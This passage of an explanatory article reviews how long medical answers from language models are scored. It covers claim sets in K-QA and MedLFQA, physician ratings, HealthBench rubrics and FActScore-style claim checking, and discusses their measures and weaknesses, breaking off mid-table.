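# Benchmarks for Long Medical Answers: Claim Sets, Physician Ratings and Rubrics

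## Background: scoring long medical answers

A benchmark for long medical answers is a set of health questions and a procedure for scoring the paragraphs that a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, writes in reply. Manes, Ronn and colleagues (2024) give a simple example in *K-QA*: "What's good for muscular pain?" In their view, a good reply names a treatment such as a muscle relaxant and also tells the patient to seek medical attention for numbness or tingling in the limbs, even though the patient did not ask about those symptoms.

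An exam key marks an answer correct when it exactly matches the stored answer. This method cannot score the reply about muscle pain, because one physician might write about rest, heat and ibuprofen, another about muscle relaxants and posture, and both replies could be sound. *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese online consultations, rejects matching against a reference answer for this reason.

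Looser matching does not help much. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, counts the short runs of words that a reply shares with a reference text. "You can take ibuprofen with this drug" and "You cannot take ibuprofen with this drug" share six of their seven words but give opposite advice. In *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2023) argued that medicine is too safety-critical for such measures and turned to human raters.

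### Why exam scores no longer separate models

Most earlier medical benchmarks avoided the difficulty of scoring long answers by using exam questions. The best known, MedQA, uses questions in the style of the United States Medical Licensing Examination. One describes a 65-year-old man with high blood pressure and a heart murmur and offers five possible causes. A program can score the response by checking whether the chosen letter matches the correct one.

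In 2023 Singhal and colleagues reported that Flan-PaLM, a Google model, scored 67.6% on MedQA, more than 17 points above the previous best. By April 2026 the top three models on the leaderboard in Vals AI's *MedQA* (2026) were within 0.15 points of one another, at about 96.4%, and the company had stopped running the test on new models. In September, Bruce's *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (2026) reported the first 100%, by Darwin, a model from the medical search company OpenEvidence. OpenEvidence had announced an earlier 100%, but that was on an official sample exam without its image questions, not on MedQA. TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models* reports that Darwin answered all 660 questions correctly and gives scores for three rivals: 99.7% for Claude Fable 5, 99.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 99.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On 660 questions,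 those scores mean two, five and six mistakes. Gaps that small could be due to luck or a few faulty questions.

Some other exams still leave models room to improve. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, ran fourteen models on four question sets, and the best score was 83.8% on Indian medical entrance questions, compared with 94.7% on MedQA. So the more lasting objection to exams is their format.

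When Nananukul and Kejriwal hid the answer choices and had another model judge the free-text replies, mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. The questions may explain part of the drop. For example, "Which of the following ultrasound findings has the highest association with aneuploidy?" (an abnormal number of chromosomes) is hardly a fair question without the four findings listed. But the choices clearly help, which Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, attribute to guessing strategies and answer biases. They conclude that standard multiple-choice scores do not reliably reflect medical competence, even though they found little evidence that the questions were in the models' training data. Exam vignettes also include the relevant facts, which patients' messages often leave out.

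### Four ways to mark a paragraph

Benchmark designers now use four methods in place of an answer key. Each method replaces one verdict on a whole paragraph with several narrower judgements. The methods differ mainly in where the items to be judged come from.

One method starts from a reference answer, ideally a physician's. Physicians or a model split it into statements, which are short assertions that make sense on their own. For muscle pain, the warning about numbness would be one statement. They then sort the statements into must-have ones, which are clinically essential, and nice-to-have ones. A grader (a person or another model) checks which statements the new answer conveys and which it contradicts. K-QA and MedLFQA both work this way. *OLAPH* (Jeong, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) introduced MedLFQA, which combines K-QA with three other question sets.

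The check can also begin with the model's answer. The grader extracts the answer's claims and looks for evidence for each one, for example in a medical reference work. Manes and colleagues took inspiration from FActScore, a general-purpose measure of this kind that reports the share of a text's facts that a reliable source supports. Claim checking is easy to apply to new questions because it needs no reference answer, but it doesn't detect omissions, such as a missing numbness warning.

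Raters can instead read the whole answer and judge it on the same axes for every question. Singhal and colleagues had clinicians judge, among other things, whether an answer agreed with scientific consensus, whether it omitted important content and how likely it was to cause harm. They used these ratings to compare clinicians' answers with those of Med-PaLM, a version of Flan-PaLM they had adapted to medicine.

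The fourth method is a rubric, a list of criteria for one conversation, each worth positive or negative points. A rubric for the muscle-pain question might award five points for the numbness warning and deduct eight for a dangerous dose. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, has a physician-written rubric for every conversation (HTN, *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems*, 2025). HealthBench Professional, from April 2026, applies the same design to tasks that clinicians bring to a chatbot in their work. *MedRealMM* uses a cheaper variant, in which a language model drafts the criteria and physicians send back corrections until they have no more to make.

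The benchmarks differ a good deal in who writes and who grades. Of the HealthBench figures below, the number of criteria comes from National Law Review's *HealthBench*. The number of physicians comes from Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for a software package that reruns the test. The details of HealthBench Professional come from OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a review for clinicians.

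| Benchmark | Year | Size | Who wrote the items | Who grades | What the score means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-QA | 2024 | 1,212 questions; 201 have reference answers, with 1,589 statements | Physicians wrote the answers; GPT-4 drafted the statements and physicians corrected them | GPT-4 | Share of must-have statements the answer conveys; number of statements it contradicts |
| MedLFQA | 2024 | 4,948 questions | GPT-4 wrote about 80% of the answers and most of the statements | BioBERT, a small model for biomedical text | Share of must-have statements the answer conveys; share of all statements it contradicts |
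| Med-PaLM ratings | 2023 | 140 questions | Researchers wrote the axes after interviews with clinicians | Nine clinicians, one per answer; five lay raters for helpfulness | Share of answers with a given rating on each axis |
| HealthBench | 2025 | 5,000 conversations; 48,562 criteria | 262 physicians | A language model | Points earned, as a share of the positive points available |
| HealthBench Professional | 2026 | 525 tasks | 190 physicians contributed | GPT-5.4 | Rubric score out of 100, after a deduction for long answers |

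### The measures behind the scores

An answer conveys a statement if it entails that statement. One text entails another if the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second. "Take 400 mg of ibuprofen every eight hours" entails "take 1,200 mg a day", because three doses of 400 mg make 1,200 mg. It contradicts "take 2,000 mg a day", and it is neutral towards "ibuprofen can upset the stomach", which may be true or false whatever the dose. Entailment can hold in one direction only. The daily total does not entail the eight-hour schedule, because 1,200 mg a day could also mean two doses of 600 mg. In K-QA the model's answer has to entail the physician's statement, while in claim checking the evidence has to entail the model's claim.

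Recall is the share of the required content that an answer includes. If the reference has four must-have statements and the answer entails three, recall is 75%. Precision is the share of the answer's content that is correct. If the answer makes ten claims and the evidence supports nine, precision is 90%. Neither figure is much use alone. An answer with one true sentence has a precision of 100%, but its recall against those four statements may be 25%.

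Manes and colleagues call their version of recall comprehensiveness. They pair it with a hallucination rate, the number of reference statements that the answer contradicts, which they describe as similar to precision. The resemblance is loose, because a false claim on a subject that the physician's answer does not cover lowers precision but does not change the hallucination rate.

Kappa and macro F1 are used to judge graders. Suppose two graders label the same 100 criteria, and each marks 80 as met and 20 as not met. They agree on 84, but would agree on about 68 if they assigned labels at random in those proportions. Kappa counts only the agreement beyond chance. Here that is 16 of a possible 32, so kappa is 0.5, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. In K-QA, pairs of physicians agreed at nearly the same rate, 83.2%, but kappa was 0.70. They had three labels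 to choose from (entailed, contradicted, neutral), and the two figures together imply that they would have agreed by chance only about 44% of the time.

Macro F1 compares a grader with a standard, usually the judgements of a group of physicians. For each label, it combines precision and recall into their harmonic mean, F1, and then averages the F1 scores across labels. Of the 84 agreements above, 72 are on "met" and 12 on "not met". Both graders marked 80 criteria as met, so F1 is 72/80, or 0.9, for "met" and 12/20, or 0.6, for "not met", which gives a macro F1 of 0.75. The averaging matters because "met" is so common in this example. A grader that marked everything as met would agree with the standard on 80 criteria out of 100, but its F1 for "not met" would be zero and its macro F1 only 0.44. HealthBench includes a check of this kind on its grader, covering more than 60,000 judgements according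 to Inspect Evals.

### Four qualities in one number

Factual accuracy is whether the sentences in an answer are true, and completeness is whether anything important is missing. Safety is whether a patient who acts on the answer could come to harm, and communication is whether that patient can understand it. An answer about muscle pain could be true in every sentence and still be unsafe if it leaves out the numbness. A model can also do better than another on one quality and worse on a second. Singhal and colleagues found that Med-PaLM omitted important information far less often than Flan-PaLM (15.3% of answers against 47.6%), but included incorrect or inappropriate content slightly more often (18.7% against 16.1%).

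Ratings on separate axes show such a trade-off, while a total rubric score can hide it. Inspect Evals classifies 39% of HealthBench's criteria as completeness, 33% as accuracy, 16% as awareness of context, 8% as communication and 4% as following instructions. Safety is not a separate category, so it is presumably covered by the others.

The same documentation has an illustrative rubric for a woman who is afraid of starting insulin, with 22 positive points available. An answer that earns all 22 but fabricates clinical information loses 8 points. Another answer fabricates nothing, but forfeits 6 points for ignoring her fear of needles and loses 2 more for being too technical. Both end with 14 points, or 64%, so someone who sees only the total cannot tell which answer contains fabricated information.

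### Why small judgements save expert time

Manes and colleagues needed roughly 400 hours of physicians' time to write and review the 201 answers in K-QA, or about two hours each. Splitting those answers into statements, with GPT-4 producing the first draft, took about 30 hours, a little over a minute per statement. Sorting the statements by importance took another 20 hours. Once this work is done, a model can grade any number of new answers against the same statements. With the Med-PaLM ratings, by contrast, clinicians have to read a new set of answers for every new model.

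A small judgement is also easier to make, and easier for someone else to check. A physician can quickly decide whether an answer tells the patient to get help for numbness, and a second physician who disagrees can point to the sentence in question. Judging whether the whole answer is good requires a physician to weigh the missing warning, the sound advice on ibuprofen and the clumsy wording together, and two physicians who disagree may struggle to say why.

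## Statements a good answer should contain: K-QA and MedLFQA

Physicians wrote all of K-QA's reference answers, while GPT-4 generated most of MedLFQA's. Using GPT-4 made it practical to build MedLFQA nearly 25 times as large as K-QA, but it meant that physicians did not check most of MedLFQA's statements.

### How physicians built K-QA

K-QA's questions come from text conversations between patients and physicians on K Health, an online clinic. Manes and colleagues, most of whom worked there, ran a small classifier to separate questions from remarks such as "sounds like hives to me". They then used simple text rules to remove messages about billing and delivery, which left about 26,000 questions. A medical professional read each one and kept only those a physician could answer without knowing the patient's history. "How do Genital herpes and HPV differ?" passed, but "Can this allergic reaction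 be related to my age?" did not.

Fewer than one question in twenty passed the filter. The final 1,212 questions average ten words and cover 172 medical conditions. The filter makes marking possible, because a question with no missing facts can have one reference answer. It also removes a difficult part of real consultations, noticing that a fact is missing and asking for it. The patients were fairly young, with two thirds between 26 and 45 and fewer than 4% over 60.

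Six K Health physicians then answered 201 of the questions, and a seventh reviewed their work. They had unlimited time and could consult sources such as UpToDate, a clinical reference work, and PubMed, an index of medical research. They were told to write for lay readers and not to use language models, so the answers are independent of the systems that K-QA tests.

Six other physicians split the answers into statements, starting from a GPT-4 draft for each answer. They could amend, remove or add statements, and did so for 6.86% of the drafts. They then discussed which statements a patient must hear. For a question about whether ringworm itches, they marked three of the four statements as must-have. They marked the fourth as nice-to-have because it was about ringworm but not itching.

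| Stage | Who did it | Physician hours | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the answers | Six physicians and a reviewer | About 400 | $26,000 | 201 answers, 88.5 words on average |
| Splitting them into statements | GPT-4, then six other physicians | About 30 | $2,000 | 1,589 statements |
| Sorting by importance | The same six physicians | About 20 | $1,500 | 892 must-have, 697 nice-to-have |

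The total comes to about 450 hours and $29,500, or $147 per answered question. Writing the answers accounted for nearly nine tenths of the cost. Sorting the statements cost little, but it determines which ones count towards comprehensiveness. Because the physicians settled the labels by discussion, K-QA has no figure for how often two of them would have sorted a statement differently.

### Either drug, but not both

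The grader judges each statement separately, which causes trouble when the parts of an answer depend on each other. Manes and colleagues give the example of a question about treating high blood pressure in patients with diabetes. The physician recommended either an ACE inhibitor or an ARB, two classes of drug that patients should not normally combine. Patients could take other drugs, such as calcium channel blockers, with either one.

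If the physicians had split this advice into two must-have statements, one recommending ACE inhibitors and one recommending ARBs, an answer that told the patient to take both would entail both statements and score 100%, even though the physician had ruled out that combination. An answer that correctly chose one would score only 50%. The guidelines therefore keep the choice in one statement: "A recommended treatment includes either ACE or ARBs, but not both." Two nice-to-have statements cover the drugs that can accompany each class.

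With the combined statement, the dangerous answer gets no credit, but a good answer can also be denied credit. "Take an ACE inhibitor" is ordinary advice, but a strict grader would find that it does not entail the combined statement, because it leaves out both the alternative and the warning. A lenient grader might accept it anyway.

GPT-4's instructions were contradictory for cases where a patient should take only one of several options. They called for a separate claim for each option, but the format they gave to follow was a single claim ending in "but not both". Where GPT-4 wrote separate claims, a physician had to notice and combine them.

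The guidelines treat conditions in the same way. "If lifestyle changes are not enough, medication may be necessary" stays whole because "medication is needed" would be a different claim. But the guidelines split lists of essential items. For a traveller to Brazil, the yellow fever and typhoid vaccinations are separate must-have statements, and an answer that mentions only one gets half the credit. Comprehensiveness counts every must-have statement equally, so a list of six warning signs counts six times as much as a single statement about the choice between two drugs.

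### One name for two hallucination rates

Let P be a model's answer, M the set of must-have statements for the question, and S the set of all its statements, including the nice-to-have ones. Manes and colleagues define their two measures as follows:

Comp(P) = |{x in M : P entails x}| / |M|

Hall(P) = |{x in S : P contradicts x}|

The vertical bars mean "the number of". Leaving out a nice-to-have statement doesn't worsen either score, but contradicting one raises the hallucination count as much as contradicting a must-have. A blank answer has a perfect hallucination count of zero because it contradicts nothing, but its comprehensiveness is also zero.

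One model's answer included the claim that there were "no known major interactions" between Buspar, an anxiety drug, and Zoloft, an antidepressant. This counts as one contradiction, because the physician's statement was "Combining Buspar and Zoloft may increase the risk of serotonin syndrome", a potentially dangerous reaction. The answer also conveyed none of the must-have statements, so its comprehensiveness was zero. Manes and colleagues suspect that public sources did not mention the interaction and that the model therefore treated the combination as safe.

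Not every contradiction is an error of this kind. The grading instructions for GPT-4 include an example in which an answer advises people with diabetes to limit sweets to once or twice a week, while a physician's statement says they should avoid sweets. The instructions count this as a contradiction, though the more permissive advice may well be better. Hall(P) measures disagreement with the reference, whether or not the reference is right.

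K-QA's results table lists a hallucination rate of 15.4 for its best system. This is the number of contradictions per 100 answers, since 31 contradictions in 201 answers gives 15.4. It can't be the average count per answer, because an average answer has only about eight statements to contradict. The paper describes the result as roughly 30 statements out of 1,500, which fits this reading. It also reports a rate of 16.1 after excluding the questions this system declined to answer, which matches 31 contradictions in 193 answers. As a share of all 1,589 statements, 31 is only 2%.

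Jeong and colleagues kept the name for MedLFQA but changed the formula:

Hall(P) = |{x in S : P contradicts x}| / |S|

This formula would give a rate of about 2% for the same 31 contradictions, instead of 15.4. Anyone who compares the two papers' hallucination rates without converting them will be off by a factor of about eight.

The published figures still differ widely after conversion. Both teams tested Mistral 7B, a small open model, on the questions that physicians had answered. Manes and colleagues report 28.4 contradictions per 100 answers, which is 57 contradicted statements, or 3.6% of the total. Jeong and colleagues report 42.4%. The teams may have used different versions of the model and different prompts, but those differences seem too small to explain the gap.

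The grader is the more likely cause. K-QA used GPT-4 and instructed it not to treat an omission as a contradiction. In one example from the instructions, an answer about abdominal pain lists two possible causes but not appendicitis, and the correct verdict is that it does not contradict a statement naming appendicitis. MedLFQA used BioBERT, a much smaller model, and the results suggest that BioBERT often made this mistake. For five open models on five sets of questions, the comprehensiveness and hallucination scores add up to between 99 and 106 in every case. If BioBERT had judged many statements neutral, the sums would have been well below 100.

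One of the sample answers supports this. Asked whether bulging eyes can be corrected, a small model replied only "Ref Davidson 23rd edition pg 1181". Jeong and colleagues subtract hallucination from comprehensiveness, and this reply scored −46.67. A page reference contradicts nothing, so it should have scored zero. Much of what MedLFQA reports as hallucination is therefore probably omission, which the subtraction penalizes twice.

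### The scores of 2024

The K-QA paper tested seven models, some of them in several configurations. "Examples" in the table means the prompt included three sample questions with comments on how to improve their answers. "Retrieval" means the model also received passages from public health websites. The last column converts the published rates into statements.

| System | Comprehensiveness | Contradictions per 100 answers | Statements contradicted, of 1,589 |
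|---|---|---|---|
| MedAlpaca 7B | 31.4% | 56.7 | 114 (7.2%) |
| Mistral 7B | 47.6% | 28.4 | 57 (3.6%) |
| GPT-4 | 57.5% | 23.9 | 48 (3.0%) |
| Bard | 62.5% | 28.4 | 57 (3.6%) |
| GPT-3.5 with examples and retrieval | 62.9% | 15.4 | 31 (2.0%) |
| GPT-4 with examples | 67.7% | 25.4 | 51 (3.2%) |

The best system left out almost a third of what the physicians considered essential. MedAlpaca, a model trained specifically for medicine, did worst on both measures.

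Adding examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's comprehensiveness by ten points, but not necessarily because its medical knowledge improved. The prompt instructed the model to include relevant information that the patient had not asked for and to consider children, pregnant women and people with chronic conditions. In one example, an answer about the antibiotic Macrobid was criticized for not mentioning late pregnancy. GPT-4 presumably knew such facts already, but the prompt specified that a good answer should include them.

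Retrieval reduced GPT-3.5's contradictions from 27.9 to 17.9 per 100 answers, but GPT-4's only from 23.9 to 22.9. Part of GPT-3.5's improvement came from refusing to answer some questions, since a refusal cannot contradict anything. The retrieval prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" when the passages did not contain the answer, and GPT-3.5 then answered only 89% of the questions.

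GPT-4 drafted the statements and did the grading, and it was also one of the models tested. The published version of the paper, from August 2024, lists GPT-4's use as both grader and tested model as a limitation.

These scores are old, and there seem to be no published K-QA results for models from 2025 or 2026. The most recent results are MedLFQA's combined scores on the physician-answered questions: 85.9 for GPT-4o, 82.8 for Claude 3 Sonnet and 52.5 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Because the combined score subtracts the hallucination rate from comprehensiveness, GPT-4o's comprehensiveness must have been at least 85.9%. Comparing this with the earlier 67.7% does not show how much the models improved, because the grader had changed.

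### How MedLFQA reached 4,948 questions

Manes and colleagues released K-QA under a permissive licence, including the questions, about a thousand, that no physician had answered. Jeong and colleagues combined it with three older collections, LiveQA, MedicationQA and HealthSearchQA. The first two contain consumers' health questions with answers. HealthSearchQA, from the Med-PaLM work, contains questions that people might type into a search engine, without answers. Jeong and colleagues aimed to give every question an answer, a list of must-have statements and a list of nice-to-have ones.

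| Source | Questions | Origin of the answers | Words per answer | Must-have statements per answer | Nice-to-have statements per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveQA | 100 | Original collection | 82.8 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| MedicationQA | 666 | Original collection | 55.5 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| HealthSearchQA | 3,077 | GPT-4 | 118.8 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| K-QA, answered questions | 201 | Physicians | 88.5 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
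| K-QA, other questions | 904 | GPT-4 | 99.9 | 2.4 | 2.0 |

GPT-4 wrote 3,981 of the answers (80%). It also wrote and sorted the statements for every question outside K-QA's answered set. Jeong and colleagues attribute the older answers in LiveQA and MedicationQA to medical experts, but Manes and colleagues say that both collections retrieved answers by matching keywords.

Using GPT-4 to write the answers saves time and money. At K-QA's rate of two hours and $129 per answer, physicians would have needed about 7,900 hours and $515,000 to write 3,981 answers, not including the work of splitting them into statements. A larger set also covers more conditions, and a few odd questions have less effect on its results.

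GPT-4 probably also influenced which questions stayed in the set. It was prompted to reply that a question was vague if it could not answer it, and MedLFQA leaves out 106 of K-QA's roughly 1,010 unanswered questions as ambiguous. A medical professional at K Health had judged every one of them answerable as written. If these exclusions were based on GPT-4's replies, the benchmark lacks some of the questions that were hardest for GPT-4.

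GPT-4's statements are also sparser. It produced one for every 23 words of its own text for the other K-QA questions, while K-QA's physicians approved about one for every 11 words of an answer. Either each GPT-4 statement covers more or some of the content has no statement. With only two or three must-have statements per question, one wrong verdict from the grader can change an answer's comprehensiveness score by 30 to 50 points.

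### Can a comparison with physicians vouch for GPT-4's answers?

Jeong and colleagues give two reasons to trust the generated material. Physicians who compared GPT-4's answers directly with K-QA's rated GPT-4's favorably, and the physicians who worked on K-QA had changed few of the statements GPT-4 drafted. Neither reason shows that the statements in MedLFQA are accurate.

For the comparison, three physicians from Seoul National University Hospital, all residents or more senior, read K-QA's answers alongside GPT-4's answers to the same questions. For each pair, they chose the better answer, or a tie, on nine axes from the Med-PaLM ratings. Jeong and colleagues report that GPT-4's answers showed better reasoning, included less irrelevant content, omitted less important information and were less likely to cause harm. They do not claim that GPT-4 did better on the other five axes, which include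 agreement with medical consensus and severity of possible harm.

They also report agreement of 98% or 99% on every axis. They counted the physicians as agreeing if at least two of the three made the same choice. With three options, three people choosing at random would meet that standard 78% of the time, because they fail only when all three choose differently. The chance figure is higher if one option is more popular than the others. The sample page from the rating form also raises doubts, because it shows two answers about the antidepressant Lexapro under a question about whether dementia is inherited, although this may be a mistake in preparing the figure.

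Even a flawless comparison would show only that one answer is better than another. An answer can win on reasoning and completeness and still contain a false sentence, which other models then have to repeat. In K-QA, GPT-4 contradicted the physicians' statements 23.9 times per 100 answers. At that rate, its 3,981 reference answers would contain roughly 950 contradictions of what a physician would have written. The prompts differed and the physicians will sometimes have been wrong, so the true number of errors could be a good deal lower, though it is unlikely to be close to zero.

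The two studies seem to disagree about omissions, but both can be right. The physicians in Seoul thought that GPT-4's answers left out less than those of K-QA's physicians, yet by K-QA's measure GPT-4 left out 42.5% of the essential content. K-QA uses its physicians' answers as the standard, so those answers are complete by definition. If GPT-4's answers to the same 201 questions were the standard, the physicians' answers would have gaps.

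GPT-4's answers can omit important information. In K-QA, a physician answering a question about Lexapro mentioned its boxed warning about suicidal thoughts in children, adolescents and young adults. Boxed warnings are the most prominent kind that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires. GPT-4's answer covered uses, dosing, side effects and withdrawal but left out this warning. The must-have statements that Jeong and colleagues show for GPT-4's answer are about what the drug treats and about consulting a healthcare provider before stopping it. An answer could include both without mentioning suicide. The omission can be seen here only because a physician had answered the same question, and no physician did so for 3,981 questions in MedLFQA.

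K-QA's physicians left 93.14% of GPT-4's draft statements unchanged. Jeong and colleagues argue from this that statements GPT-4 derives from an answer should be accurate, provided the answer itself is accurate. That condition is necessary because K-QA's physicians were checking whether GPT-4 had split a physician's answer faithfully, and a faithful split of a wrong answer produces wrong statements.

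The edit rate of 6.86% is also less impressive than it sounds, because it means roughly 110 changes in 201 answers, or about one for every two answers. Going by the averages in the table, MedLFQA has around 23,000 statements that no physician reviewed. If 6.86% of those needed correction, about 1,600 faulty statements would remain. This estimate assumes that GPT-4 did equally well with MedLFQA's simpler prompt. K-QA's prompt had rules for lists, conditions and alternatives, along with three worked examples. MedLFQA's had one example, and GPT-4 had to write the answer, split it into statements and sort them in a single reply.

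The most serious gap is that the edit rate doesn't show whether GPT-4 can decide which statements are must-have, because physicians made that decision in K-QA. In MedLFQA, GPT-4 made it for all but 201 questions. Comprehensiveness counts only must-have statements, so for most of the benchmark it measures what share of the statements GPT-4 labeled must-have also appear in another model's answer.

### Models that answer like GPT-4

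This could favour models whose answers resemble GPT-4's. Two sound answers to a broad question such as "tell me about Lexapro" may include different facts. A model trained on GPT-4's output will tend to include the same facts as GPT-4, which would raise its score even if it had no more medical knowledge than other models.

K-QA allows a rough test of whether reference answers written by GPT-4 favour models from its own family. The questions in its two parts come from the same clinic, but physicians wrote the reference answers for one part and GPT-4 wrote them for the other. GPT-4o's combined score was 85.9 against the physicians' answers and 83.7 against GPT-4's. Claude 3 Sonnet, from a rival company, scored 82.8 and 80.1. GPT-4o's lead was therefore 3.1 points with the physicians' answers and 3.6 with GPT-4's, which is no real sign of such a bias.

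All five small open models, by contrast, lost between 15 and 30 points when the references came from GPT-4, and Mistral 7B fell from 15.8 to −14.4. Perhaps the large commercial models have come to answer in similar ways, which would make GPT-4's answers a better reference for Claude than for a small model. Or the questions that physicians had not answered may be harder for small models. A cleaner test would score every model twice on the 201 questions that physicians did answer, once against their answers and once against GPT-4's.

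### Statements that go out of date

Reference answers can become outdated as medical advice changes. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge this risk for MedLFQA, whose knowledge dates from a fixed point. K-QA has the same problem. In its Lexapro answer, the physician wrote that the drug is not approved for children under 12, but in 2023 the FDA approved it for generalized anxiety disorder in children aged seven and older.

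The error penalizes newer models. An answer that gives the current age limit would contradict a statement based on the physician's sentence and be recorded as a hallucination, while an answer from a model with older training data would match the statement. The grader can't correct for this because it only compares the two texts and doesn't check which is right. Someone has to review the statements when guidelines change, which for MedLFQA would mean checking about 24,000 of them.

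### MedLFQA's answers as ground truth

Later researchers have used MedLFQA's answers to decide which medical claims are true. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) uses them to develop a filter that deletes doubtful claims from a model's answer and guarantees how often the remaining text is free of errors.

The filter needs examples with known errors. Cherian and colleagues put MedLFQA's questions to GPT-3.5-Turbo and had GPT-4o split the replies into claims. They then asked GPT-3.5-Turbo whether MedLFQA's answer supported each claim. Each claim also received a confidence score, and the filter removes every claim that scores below a cutoff. Conformal prediction, a statistical technique, sets the cutoff from the labelled examples so that

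Pr(no unsupported claim remains) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the error rate that the user will accept. With α at 0.1, at least nine filtered answers in ten should contain no unsupported claim. The price is length. At that setting, a basic confidence score kept 24% of the claims on average, and the improved score that Cherian and colleagues developed kept 39%. For a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee removed nearly the whole answer, while a 63% guarantee left it almost intact.

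Even if the mathematics is sound, the guarantee can be weaker than it appears, because "unsupported" means unsupported by MedLFQA's answer. If GPT-4 left out a true fact, the filter learns to treat that fact as an error. If GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo share a misconception, it is labelled correct, and the 90% guarantee does not protect against it. Cherian and colleagues call the answers "pseudo-ground-truth". Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, apply a similar filter to general-knowledge questions and list correct annotations among the assumptions behind the guarantee.

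Cherian and colleagues also found that some HealthSearchQA prompts had nothing to do with health, and removed them. MedLFQA had included these prompts with reference answers and must-have statements, which suggests that nobody had read through the whole set.

*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) uses Cherian and colleagues' labels to test a method that limits the share of false claims among those a filter keeps. The measured share stayed at or below the target at every level tested. The paper calls MedLFQA's answers "reference answers" and the unsupported claims "false". In most cases, a "false" claim is one for which GPT-3.5-Turbo found no support in an answer that GPT-4 had written.

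## Checking the claims an answer makes

K-QA's grader detects an error only if the physician's answer covered the same point. Claim checking starts from the model's answer, so any sentence in it can lose marks. It requires a method for splitting the answer into claims and a source of evidence to check them against. Changing either the method or the source can move the same answer's score by tens of points.

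### How an answer becomes a percentage

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) designed the procedure in *FActScore* for biographies written by language models. They split the text into claims because a single sentence often mixes true and false information, as 40% of ChatGPT's sentences did in their tests.

Suppose a model answers the question about muscle pain with "Ibuprofen can help with this, and it also reduces inflammation. I'm sorry you're in so much pain." A second model splits the answer into claims and rewrites each one so that it makes sense without the rest of the answer. For example, "Ibuprofen can help with this" becomes "Ibuprofen can help with muscle pain". The second model drops the expression of sympathy because it can't be checked against a textbook. A search tool then looks for passages about each remaining claim, and a grader decides whether those passages support the claim.

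Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, do the splitting and rewriting in separate steps and filter out claims that are repeated or irrelevant to the question. Two doctors checked 469 of the resulting claims and judged 96.4% faithful to the original text.

For an answer y, its list of claims A and a source of evidence C, Min and colleagues define factual precision as

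f(y) = |{a in A : C supports a}| / |A|

A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts it answers. Refusals don't count, so a model can raise its score by declining hard questions. ChatGPT scored 58.3% after declining 14% of the biographies, while InstructGPT, an older model that almost never declined, scored 42.5%. Like any measure of precision, FActScore also doesn't penalize omissions.

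FActScore treats a claim that the source contradicts the same as one the source never mentions. Jung and colleagues separate the two by multiplying the share of supported claims by one minus the share of contradicted claims. Suppose an answer makes ten claims, and the source supports seven, contradicts one and doesn't mention two. Its FActScore is 70%, while their stricter formula gives it 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%.

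### Why medicine is harder than biography

The FActScore formula rests on three assumptions: nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, every claim matters equally, and the source neither contradicts nor repeats itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because these come reasonably close to meeting all three assumptions, but medical answers and medical literature do not.

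Experts often disagree about whether a medical claim is factual. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) had eighteen medical experts label model answers. On a scale similar to kappa, their agreement was 0.51 on whether a claim was factual and 0.74 on whether an answer contained a must-have statement. The two experts who tested the grader for Jung and colleagues also agreed less often on precision labels (69%) than on recall labels (83%). Checking claims therefore seems to require a harder judgement than K-QA does.

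When all claims are weighted equally, a wrong maximum dose lowers an answer's score by the same amount as a wrong approval date. Several medical papers can also report the same clinical trial, so they are not independent confirmations of a claim. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that models that verify medical claims give such papers too much weight.

The way doctors write also makes their answers hard to split into claims. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) tested claim splitting on 300 answers from a Reddit forum where verified doctors reply to patients. A language model had first expanded the answers with explanations and sympathy, under instructions not to change the advice. In one answer, the patient might be referred to a specialist if their tests were rare or uncommon. FActScore's method split this sentence into three claims: the tests are rare,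 the tests are uncommon, and someone may recommend a specialist. The first two claims turn a condition into a fact, and the third leaves the condition out.

Instructions are hard to check because a sentence like "Take ibuprofen for your pain" is neither true nor false. A splitter has to turn it into a statement such as "Ibuprofen relieves pain", which is easier to check but leaves out the advice that this patient should take it. Hedges are also difficult. If the splitter drops "may" from "Ibuprofen may upset your stomach", the claim becomes too strong, but if it keeps the word, hardly any evidence could refute the claim. Doctors also write sentences such as "I spoke to your doctor", which can't be confirmed from a medical library.

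For MedScore, Huang, DeLucia and colleagues wrote new splitting instructions that address these problems, with eight worked examples. They compared the results with those of FActScore and VeriScore, a general-purpose method that keeps only claims it classifies as verifiable. Two annotators reviewed the claims from three answers and judged 14 of FActScore's 75 claims valid, 28 of MedScore's 39, and nine of VeriScore's ten. VeriScore had the highest share of valid claims, but it missed most of the valid content and extracted no claims from 44 of the 300 answers. Three answers are a small sample, but across all 300, FActScore also extracted the most claims per answer and VeriScore the fewest.

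### An ulcer, a blood thinner and three ways to split

An answer might say, "Most people can take ibuprofen for muscle pain unless they have a stomach ulcer, and it is safe with warfarin." The advice about ulcers is sound, but the advice about warfarin, a blood thinner, is dangerous because taking it with ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding.

| Split | Claims | Verdicts | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|
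| Too coarse | The whole sentence | Unsupported if the grader notices the warfarin, supported if it does not | 0% or 100% |
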